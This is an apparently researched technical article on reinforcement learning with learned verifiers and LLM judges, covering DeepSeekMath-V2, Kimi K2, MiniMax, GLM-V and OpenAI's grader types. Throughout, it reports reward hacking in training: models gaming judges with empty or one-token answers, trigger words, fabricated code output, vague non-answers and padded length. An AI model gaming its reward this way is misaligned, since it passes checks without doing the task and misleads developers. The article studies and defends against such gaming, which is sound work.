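2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m meta-verification assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
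3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. In any other case, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to experts.

The procedure relies on the observations that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one and that repeated analyses find more errors. If each analysis had a 20% chance of noticing a particular error, eight independent analyses would all miss it about 17% of the time, and 32 would all miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

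However, analyses from one model are not fully independent. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, running more analyses won't help. A proof with that error gets a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept the error. The writer is also likely to make the same mistakes as the verifier, because DeepSeek starts each round's writer from the verifier and, from the second round, starts the verifier from a model that can both write and verify proofs.

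This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they don't give the agreement rate or the values of n, m and k. The agreement rate for proofs labelled 1 would be the most useful figure, because it would reveal shared blind spots.

### What the competition results show about the verifier

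DeepSeek compared DeepSeekMath-V2 with OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking-High and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, about as hard as those in China's national high-school math league. Each model wrote eight proofs per problem, and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored highest in all five subject areas. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, by majority vote over eight analyses. Only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with that verifier, so the comparison has the same weakness as Tencent's experiment.

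The competition results are more reliable, since mathematicians graded the proofs.

| Competition | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 98.3% |

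The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

The model reached these scores through a long search. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in all. In each round, it selected the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that had found faults. It then wrote a new proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

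Proofs of the 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the mathematicians accepted them. On the remaining four, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the verifier is strict, because a lenient one would have accepted a flawed proof and ended the search early. But the sample is only 24 problems, which resemble the ones the verifier trained on. Passing 64 checks is also much harder than getting the single good score that the writer's reward formula requires.

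Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold at the same olympiad some months earlier. Shao and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's system, a version of its Deep Think model, as reasoning purely in natural language. They take its medal to show that language models can verify complex proofs.

The medal shows that the system wrote correct proofs, but not whether a learned verifier helped produce them. A verifier may have rewarded the system in training or chosen among its attempts, but the training signal could also have come from human scores and problems with checkable answers.

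Google DeepMind researchers also created IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems with guidelines for grading proofs. Human experts did the grading for the published results, so those results concern how finished proofs are graded, not how rewards are computed. DeepSeek had its own experts apply the guidelines. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than Deep Think on the 30 basic problems and was competitive on the 30 advanced ones.

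### What DeepSeek carried into its general models

DeepSeek released its next general model, DeepSeek-V3.2, within days of DeepSeekMath-V2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a reward setup much like R1's. Rules determine the outcome reward for reasoning and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. For general tasks, a generative reward model judges each response against criteria written for that prompt.

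DeepSeek used the proof verifier's method in an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, by adding the dataset and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2 to its training. It trained Speciale only on reasoning data and relaxed the penalty on long responses. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2025) reported gold-level results for Speciale at the IMO, the CMO and two programming contests. It is hard to say how much the proof rewards contributed to these results, because Speciale could also reason at greater length than the standard model.

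The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a precedent for the self-judging in *DeepSeek-V4*, in which V3 took votes over its own judgements to give itself feedback on open-ended questions. DeepSeek says that training V4 to judge needs only a small set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to the evaluation.

In V4, these rewards also affect the final model less directly. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in different domains. It then trained the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on responses the final model had written. This step replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning used for V3.2. A judge's errors can therefore affect the final model only through their effect on the specialists.

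The description of V4's training doesn't mention the proof verifier, but an evaluation prompt suggests that some of the proof training carried over. When DeepSeek tested its largest V4 model on mathematics at the highest level of effort, it used a prompt that asks for a rigorous proof of any answer, in almost the same words as the start of DeepSeekMath-V2's proof-writing prompt. Models usually respond best to prompts they have trained on, so the mathematics specialist probably trained on proofs in that format. It is less certain whether a learned verifier scored those proofs.

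DeepSeek has since put more effort into creating problems that are easy to check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes automated pipelines that generate tasks with reference solutions and reward signals. It introduces no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all of the model's gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of such data.

### Kimi K2 and answers with no proof either

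A mathematical proof is either valid or not, even when it is hard to tell which. Creative writing and open-ended advice don't have a correct answer in that sense, so developers usually grade them by comparing responses or using rubrics. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a general model, describes a "self-critique" reward for these tasks, in which the model ranks its own responses.

The Kimi Team first taught the model to judge by fine-tuning it on examples of preferences. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as critic and compares them in pairs using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics set out the values the team wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to eliminate reward hacking, and human annotators write the third kind for particular types of instruction. The team can make some rubrics mandatory, and the model decides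 how much weight to give the rest.

A model that grades itself could drift towards responses that are easy for it to produce. To prevent this, the team keeps updating the critic with responses to questions that have checkable answers. Presumably the critic judges two solutions to a mathematics problem, a checker determines which is right, and the critic learns from the result. The team expects the improvement to transfer to tasks without checkable answers.

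How much a critic's practice at spotting wrong solutions transfers probably depends on the task. It should help the critic judge factual accuracy or depth of reasoning, both of which the rubrics cover, but it's less clear why it would help with creativity. The team reports broad improvements, including in creative writing, but doesn't give the critic's accuracy in its description of the method, so readers can't tell whether the updates kept the critic reliable.

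Ranking would also work badly for proofs. If a model writes eight wrong proofs, DeepSeek's verifier can give each one 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. A ranking would still reward the least bad proof. StepFun partly avoids this problem in *Step 3.5 Flash* by comparing every response with the same fixed reference response, so a response does well only if it seems better than the reference. For long research reports, StepFun's judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied, a three-level scale like the one DeepSeek uses for proofs.

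The Kimi Team also uses learned judges for some tasks it calls verifiable. A program checks length limits, while a language model judges whether responses follow instructions that require more interpretation. The team added a "hack-check" layer to catch responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. It also trained a judge that checks each sentence of a response for factual claims unsupported by the material provided, and used this judge as a reward model. Both tools target the kind of false claim that DeepSeek found its proof writer making.

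*Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds images and a system called Agent Swarm, in which the model divides a task among copies that work in parallel. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such systems, the reward for the coordinating model is

r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term rewards performance on the task, and the other two encourage the model to run subtasks in parallel and to finish them. These two terms concern how the model organises its work, and they don't make an open-ended result easier to judge. According to the review, Kimi's system is the best-documented industrial one of its kind, but the public materials are not enough to reproduce its training.

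### Machine-checked proofs

A developer can avoid learned proof verifiers by having the model write in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle. A program then checks every step, and if the proof passes, the stated theorem follows. The program rejects a proof with a gap, however plausible or confident it sounds. The incomplete proof that 2^19 − 1 is prime, for example, would fail until the model ruled out 647 as a divisor. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, ranks learned verifiers below executable checks because their soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed".

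Producing formal proofs used to mean accepting much worse performance or using much more computation. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof needed intensive computation to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO. Shao and colleagues note that ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems in 2025. DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five, with proofs written in prose. On olympiad problems, at least, developers no longer have to give up much to get a machine-checked result.

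The two methods can also be combined. In the most demanding mathematics test in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model wrote candidate proofs in prose and filtered them using the self-verification method from DeepSeekMath-V2. An agent then used the surviving proofs to guide its writing of Lean proofs, which counted only if a strict formal checker accepted them. This pipeline scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam. A false positive from the learned verifier does little harm here, because a flawed prose proof that passes the filter wastes some computation and then fails in Lean.

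Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Someone translating "2^19 − 1 is prime" could mistakenly write that 2^19 − 1 has no prime factor below 100. That statement is true and much easier to prove, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. Other errors are harder to spot. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem about differences can become trivial if the translator chooses the wrong type of number.

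A related problem arises in software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model with rewards from the verifier for Dafny, a programming language that can check code against a formal specification. The model's reward rose quickly over roughly 200,000 verifier calls. But code that compiled earned partial credit even if it failed verification, and the paper cautions that a rising reward shows progress at satisfying the verification pipeline, not necessarily at the original task.

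For a competition with 12 problems, a mathematician can read every formal statement before the model starts. A developer that wants to train on thousands of problems like those DeepSeek collected would probably have a model translate them into Lean. Someone then has to check that each translation means the same as the original. If there are too many for people to check, a learned verifier has to do it, and although it judges a shorter text than a full proof, it can still be wrong.

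## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a learned verifier?

Every learned verifier makes mistakes. If a developer only uses the verifier to measure a finished model, each mistake shifts the score slightly. But if the verifier computes rewards during training, the model learns from those mistakes, and any mistake the model can trigger at will lets it earn reward without solving the problem.

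### How a false positive becomes a habit

When a verifier mistakenly accepts one response in a group of 16 wrong ones, that response gets an advantage of about +3.87. If eight of the 16 responses are right and the verifier makes no errors, each right response gets +1. The wrongly accepted response therefore affects the model's update almost four times as strongly as a correct response to a question of medium difficulty.

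Even with a 1% false-positive rate, the verifier will accept at least one answer in about 15% of the groups where every answer is wrong. In a batch with 200 questions that the model can't solve, that is about 30 groups.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on whether the model can trigger the same error again. If the errors are random, each of the 16 wrong responses is equally likely to be the one accepted. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so each response's expected advantage is zero, and the updates cancel out over many groups. Random errors therefore slow learning without reinforcing any particular behavior.

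If a phrase always makes the verifier accept a response, the phrase spreads, however rare it is at the start. On questions the model can't solve, a response always gets an advantage of +3.87 when it is the only one with the phrase. That advantage shrinks to +1 when half the responses use the phrase and to zero when all of them do. By then the verifier accepts every wrong answer. The model also stops learning from questions it could have solved, because right and wrong responses now earn the same reward.

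Repeatable false negatives tend to become rarer during training, because the model learns to avoid the forms of answer that the verifier rejects. But if the verifier rejects every form of the right answer to a question, the model gets no reward for solving it and learns nothing from it.

### Testing the mechanism with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small open models, which got about 20% of answers right before training and about 90% after training with an error-free verifier.

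| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts, at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejecting right answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejecting right answers written in English | Much slower learning at first, then improvement |
| Accepting answers close to the right one | Improvement that stopped early |
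| Accepting any response containing "Certainly" | Improvement that stopped early |
| Accepting any response containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

At first, the verifier that rejected English marked almost every correct answer wrong, but both models recovered, one by learning to answer in Chinese and the other by learning to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate reached almost 100% within about 50 steps, and nearly every response then earned the same reward.

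The difference between the two trigger words comes from the behaviour that accompanies them. A model can write "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic properly. A model rewarded for "python" learned to write code and make up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage":

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here t is the trigger and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. If C(t) is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, and rewarding them usually leads to a plateau. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is already common, rewarding it leads to collapse. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) tended to disappear because the reward for right answers made them less likely.

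In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a band around the right one. Keeping only the half of the band above or below the right answer reduced the verifier's initial error rate but made the final result worse, so a developer comparing the two verifiers by accuracy would have chosen the more harmful one. The one-sided band probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

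The experiment used one arithmetic task and errors the researchers designed, so it can't show how often real verifiers have such weaknesses. It also used groups of four, where a lone false positive gets +1.73 instead of +3.87.

The effect of a verifier's errors also depends on how many questions it accepts the same wrong answer for. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a verifier that accepted a wrong answer to each. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers constant and varied how many questions shared the same one. Under GRPO, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points during training when each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, and rose by about 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted on every question.

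This happens because all the questions share one set of parameters. When the verifier accepts the wrong answer on one question, training makes that answer more likely on every question, and when the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely on every question. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model.

They also compared two repairs to the verifier that removed equal numbers of errors. The model had 98.7% true accuracy after the repair that removed the error shared by all the questions, and 90.9% after the one that removed the scattered errors. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the difference.

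This is a much simpler setting than a language model trained against a learned verifier, but it suggests that ByteDance's Seed-Verifier did little harm when it misjudged an unusual recurrence, because that error affects a few questions at most. Wording that makes a verifier accept any answer would be far more dangerous.

### What developers saw in their own training runs

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by the GLM-V Team at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives two examples from models that work with images and text. In one experiment, the team trained a model on several kinds of task at once. The team had carefully tuned the verifier for science and mathematics, but not the verifiers for miscellaneous questions about single images and about multiple images.

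On the single-image questions, the model changed its outputs in ways that raised the reward without improving accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and scores on science benchmarks fell sharply, even though the science verifier was sound. The team attributes the collapse to the multi-image reward. The experiment used two weak verifiers, so it doesn't establish how much damage each one did, but it shows that a good verifier in one subject may not protect that subject from a bad verifier in another.

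The team's other example comes from pilot experiments that ran for more than 500 iterations. When asked to count objects, the model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". When asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered only that the velocity was very close to the speed of light. Some language-model judges accepted these answers, perhaps because neither contradicts the reference. But neither gives a specific value, so a program that had to parse a number would have rejected both.

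These failures led the team to narrow what the judge has to do. The team had tried using a language model to find the final answer in each response, but it was often inaccurate, especially on very long or repetitive responses. The model in training must now mark its final answer, and the verifier compares only the marked text with the reference. The rules for comparing answers also vary by subject. For example, 43 and 43.0 are equal in a mathematics problem but not when the task is to copy text from an image. For many tasks, a program tries to match the answer first, and a language model judges it only if the program finds no match.

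*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a bias towards length. MiniMax used rules for mathematics, logic, programming and software tasks, and a generative reward model for another 25,000 questions. On science and factual questions, the reward model graded the response against a reference answer on a five-level scale. On open-ended questions, it judged whether the response was worse than, similar to or better than a reference response.

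MiniMax found that its reward model favored longer responses regardless of the quality of their reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax tried to prevent this by varying the lengths in the reward model's training data, adding adversarial examples and changing the architecture, but the bias often still appeared during reinforcement learning. MiniMax had also tested the reward model against human labels and on picking the best of several responses, but both tests used responses from a model that wasn't being trained to maximize the reward model's score.

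MiniMax therefore tracked during training whether responses were getting longer without any improvement in task success or depth of reasoning, and recalibrated the reward model as soon as they were. It also limited the influence of extreme rewards and began training with rule-checked tasks only, adding the others gradually. It doesn't report how often it had to recalibrate or whether the bias was worse on questions with reference answers. StepFun builds a similar precaution into its reward in *Step 3.5 Flash*, where the reward model's score includes a length penalty and responses with fabricated citations get zero.

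Longer answers can also be a sign that a model is improving on the kind of criteria it was trained on while getting worse on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small model on medical questions, with a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria and added up the points. The model's score on that kind of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long.

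Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help. The model had learned to collect points for easy advice while burying or missing the decision that mattered, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care. Grouping the criteria, so that a response earned points only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered a third of the loss. The reward could be wrong even when the judge was right about every item, because the developer had combined the verdicts in the wrong way. A reference-matching verifier avoids this problem because it makes only one judgment.

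### How easily can a model fool a verifier that has the reference answer?

DeepSeek's published example of reward hacking involved a helpfulness score, not a verifier that compares answers with references. The best tests of that kind of verifier come from outside the frontier labs. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several verifiers. In most runs, a rule-based checker checked each response first, and a language model rechecked any it rejected.

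The model trained with rules alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests. Adding a small general-purpose reasoning model as a second judge raised the average to 57.3%. The researchers then fine-tuned that judge to make it more accurate. Among answers the rules had not accepted, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%.

Training with the better judge gave a worse result, 55.6% at best. After about 450 iterations, the judge's reward jumped, but GPT-4o's assessment of the model's answers did not. True performance later collapsed. The model had learned to produce answers with no mathematical content that the judge accepted, including single symbols and long stretches of nonsense.

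Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of empty or misleading answer to see how widespread the weakness was. Fine-tuning their own judge had raised the success rate of misleading introductions from about 22% to 35%. The untrained judge was also vulnerable, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained against it had not exploited the weakness. The researchers suspect that the model wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, a verifier that works in one training run could fail when used to train a more capable model.

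xVerify, a fine-tuned verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first, was much harder to fool. When the researchers used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to steer the verdict. ByteDance expects the opposite, that detailed reasoning makes loopholes harder to exploit. Both could be partly right. Reasoning helps a verifier recognise an unfamiliar form of a right answer, which says little about how it handles an answer designed to mislead it.

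*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that accuracy and robustness are different. The researchers began investigating after one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting. They then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, paired with questions and reference answers from five datasets, and measured the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test with human labels.

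| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Tencent's trained 7B verifier | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same 7B model with added examples | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

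The judges' accuracies differ by about three percentage points, but their rates of accepting an empty response range from 0.1% to 80.6%. VerifyBench could not reveal this difference because models rarely write empty responses until training rewards them for it.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also scored Qwen3's responses on some general tasks and supplied the rewards in Tencent's earlier experiment. Tencent trained its 7B verifier on the larger model's verdicts, but the 7B verifier is far more robust than the larger model. The earlier comparison, in which models trained with either judge performed about equally well, therefore understates the 7B verifier's advantage.

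To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from the small verifier's training data, had a language model write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as wrong. These sentences usually contain a plan for solving the problem but no solution. Adding them to the original 160,000 examples almost eliminated the problem, even for empty responses that were not in the training data. However, the added examples address one kind of exploit, and the researchers didn't test whether others would appear in a long training run.

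Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. It reduced the average acceptance rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 66.8% to 50.9%, but increased that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%. These were ordinary chat models prompted to reason, so the result doesn't directly apply to verifiers trained to reason.

Hiding the question from the judge helped much more. On MATH, the larger Qwen judge's acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8%, possibly because a judge that sees an easy question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and approves the response even though it is empty. But the judge needs the question for some comparisons, such as whether 0.5π and 90° are the same. Hiding it also helped less on a set of broader reasoning questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

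Huang and colleagues report a very different figure for the same Qwen judge, which accepted only 1.2% of their misleading answers on average. Their questions, answers and prompt were all different. A judge's robustness seems to depend on the whole setup, so a developer can't infer it from the choice of model alone. A technical report that names the judge but omits the prompt therefore leaves a serious gap.

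### Correcting for errors and renewing the verifier

If a developer knows how often a verifier is wrong, it can adjust the updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways of doing so. With ρ⁺ as the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ as the false-negative rate, the "backward" correction replaces the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

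If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses (ρ⁺) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻), an accepted response gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Averaged over the verifier's errors, the reward is exactly 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one.

This has no effect if the developer puts r̂ into the usual GRPO formula, which removes any rescaling applied equally to every response. The researchers therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages. Their "forward" correction weights accepted responses by ρ⁻ and rejected ones by ρ⁻ − 1 (0.2 and −0.8 in the example). It requires only the false-negative rate and was more stable when the verifier made many errors.

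During training, a small language model re-examines a random sample of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected, which gives an estimate of the checker's false-negative rate. Suppose the checker accepts 400 responses and rejects 600, and the model overturns 5 rejections in a sample of 60. That implies about 50 wrongly rejected responses, so the false-negative rate is about 50/450, or 11%.

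Both corrections improved training with artificial and real verifier errors, but they assume that the error rates don't depend on the response's content. The researchers acknowledge that a misleading phrase breaks this assumption, although the corrections still helped in their tests of more complicated errors. A reliable exploit is harder to correct for because the verifier accepts it just as it accepts a right answer, so both corrections give the exploit and the right answer the same value. The corrections are best suited to the errors that rule-based checkers make.

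To counter exploits, a developer needs labels from a source the model hasn't learned to fool. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to restore learning in the cases that had plateaued, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct work. This remedy requires a reliable check on the same questions, which a developer lacks when it turns to a learned verifier. Mixing in other questions that rules can check may not be enough, as the GLM-V Team found.

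Occasional real outcomes can also keep a verifier up to date. In a small experiment with code, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) trained a model against a fixed learned reward model. The model's score from the reward model rose while its reward from running the programs fell by 90%. When the reward model was retrained on real results for a tenth of the data, the model earned six times as much true reward as with the fixed version. It also did better than with a reward model updated by an LLM judge on the same budget. This is a reason for caution about DeepSeek's proof verifier, which supplied its own labels in the last two rounds of training.

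Reddy and Karmakar also show that selecting outputs by verifier score can exploit the verifier's errors even without training the model. They generated many short programs for each task and kept the one that a simple learned verifier scored highest. The quality of the chosen program peaked at about 512 candidates. With 2,048 candidates, it fell to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 when they chose by running the programs. A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad program that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's rejection sampling carries less of this risk because they kept accepted responses from small groups instead of searching thousands for the highest score.

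### Rules or a learned verifier?

The most common error of rule-based checkers, rejecting a right answer, is hard for a model to exploit. But the model learns less when its right answers are rejected, and this loss grows as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and write the answers in less predictable forms. On one set of science questions, the rules accepted only 47% of right answers, and adding a learned verifier improved the trained model's score by 3.6 points.

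Complicated answers strengthen the case for a learned verifier. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares the program Math-Verify with OpenAI's o3 on 168 answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions, that the two graded differently. Human labels matched o3's verdict on 158 of them (94.05%) and Math-Verify's on the other 10. This shows that o3 is more reliable when the two disagree on such answers, but it doesn't measure Math-Verify's overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out every answer on which they agreed.

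The same researchers trained four models on problems of this kind with a strong language model as the verifier. The models also improved by 7.5% to 17.5% on AIME 2024, where the answers are plain numbers. They could not have improved there by learning to fool the verifier, so training against a learned verifier can produce real gains.

Rule-based verifiers are not always safe either. In Tencent's experiment, performance declined sharply as training continued with a loose rule that accepted any response containing the reference answer. A numerical tolerance can also let a model repeatedly get credit for wrong answers, although a tolerance of one part in 10,000 leaves far less room for this than the wide bands that Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced. The risk depends on how much a model can gain without solving the problem, which is usually less when the verifier is a strict program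 than when it is a language model.

Many developers combine rules with a learned verifier that reviews only the answers the rules reject. This saves computation and recovers correct answers that the rules missed. But it gives almost no protection against false positives, because the rules reject nearly all wrong answers, and the learned verifier then reviews them. The run that collapsed in the experiments by Huang and colleagues used this arrangement.

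For numerical answers, strict rules are usually the better choice because they reject few correct answers and are hard to exploit. For expressions, scientific explanations and other answers that rules often misjudge, a learned verifier is worth the risk if the developer keeps checking it during training. Huang and colleagues did this by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having a stronger model grade the responses. They never used its grades as rewards, so the model in training gained nothing by exploiting the stronger model's weaknesses. A growing gap between the stronger model's grades and the verifier's is an early sign of hacking, and the developer can then return to a checkpoint from before the gap opened.

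## What do reinforcement fine-tuning services show about model graders?

A reinforcement fine-tuning service lets customers train the provider's model with a reward they design. The customer uploads prompts and a grader, and the provider runs the reinforcement learning, using the grader's scores as rewards. OpenAI began with a research programme in December 2024 and later opened the service to organisations using its small reasoning model o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*.

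OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* includes a log from a real training job. The token counts in the log imply that GPT-4o graded 501 responses in a single step, so OpenAI's training system can take its rewards from a language model. The log doesn't show how OpenAI trained o4-mini or any of its other models. The company could have used rules, a much better verifier than any it offers customers, or a mixture.

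The log also contains a rare indication of how much computation grading takes. GPT-4o wrote about 139 tokens for each grade, while the model in training wrote about 3,376 for each response. The grader therefore added only about 4% to the text generated, though it also had to read each response.

### OpenAI's grader types

OpenAI's *Graders* describes four basic types and a way to combine them.

| Grader | How it scores a response |
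|---|---|
| String check | 1 or 0, depending on whether the response matches or contains a given text |
| Text similarity | A number reflecting how close the wording is to the reference |
| Score model | A number from a language model that the customer prompts |
| Python | A number from a program that the customer writes |
| Multigrader | A formula applied to the scores of other graders |

If the reference answer is 524288, an exact string match gives 2^19 a score of 0. A check that the response contains the reference would accept "524288 or 524289", which is the same weakness as the loose rule in Tencent's experiment. A text similarity grader would give 524289 a high score because only one digit is wrong. A Python grader can use SymPy, which OpenAI supplies, to determine that 2^19 equals 524288.

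Python graders have no network access, so they can't call a language model. A customer who wants a model's judgement has to use a score-model grader.

### The score-model grader

The customer chooses a grader model and a range of scores, and writes a prompt with placeholders in double curly brackets. Each time OpenAI grades a response, it replaces placeholders such as item.reference_answer with data the customer uploaded with the question, and placeholders such as sample.output_text with the response.

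With those two placeholders, the grader is a reference-matching verifier. If the customer leaves out the reference, the grader has to judge correctness without it. OpenAI's example includes the reference and the response but omits the question. Zhao and colleagues found that hiding the question made judges much harder to fool, though OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason for omitting it. OpenAI lists no placeholder for the model's hidden chain of thought, so a grader can't penalise bad reasoning that leads to a right answer.

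OpenAI's example prompt for a model grader assigns 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer that is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. A grader that followed this prompt literally would probably give 2^19 a score of 0.5 when the reference answer is 524288, even though the two are equal.

The grader returns a number called "result" and a list of "steps", each with a description and a conclusion. OpenAI says this gives the grader space to think through the score. But the published format puts the result before the steps. If a chat model such as GPT-4o fills in the fields in that order, it writes the score before its reasons, so the reasons can't improve the score. It would work more like ByteDance's Seed-Verifier than a chain-of-thought verifier. A reasoning model such as o3 can reason before it fills in either field.

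OpenAI clips the grader's result to the range the customer sets. With a range of 0 to 1, a result of 1.4 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 0. OpenAI suggests a prompt could ask for −1 when a response breaks some condition, but that only works as a penalty if the range includes −1. A result that isn't a number becomes 0, whereas NVIDIA advises developers to set such cases aside.

OpenAI permits nine grader models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini. A customer could use o4-mini to grade a copy of itself. All nine are general-purpose models, and the customer can't substitute a verifier fine-tuned to compare answers, like those that Moonshot AI and ByteDance built. The choice of grader matters for security as well as accuracy, since GPT-4o accepted empty responses more than twice as often as o1 in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

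### A combined grader, with numbers

OpenAI's main guide works through a task about a fictional company, Copernicus, that answers customers' questions about its security policy. The model must return a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string check compares the label with the reference label, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1 after reading the policy and a reference explanation. The combined score is

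0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score

One question asks whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the right label is "needs review". The table applies the formula to four possible responses, using explanation scores from the examples in OpenAI's grading prompt.

| Label | Explanation | Label score | Explanation score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
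| Needs review | Stored data is encrypted, but transit needs a review | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Needs review | All data is protected with encryption | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Yes | Stored data is encrypted, but transit needs a review | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Data is encrypted in transit and in storage | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

OpenAI calls the updates "policy-gradient" but doesn't name its training algorithm. Under the GRPO formula, the four responses would get advantages of about +1.50, +0.12, −0.35 and −1.27.

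If the model learns to fool GPT-4o, the string check still caps the score of a response with the wrong label at 0.5. But the model can get that 0.5 without working out the label. Multiplying the two scores would prevent this, since any response with the wrong label would get 0, but the model would then learn nothing from a group in which every label is wrong.

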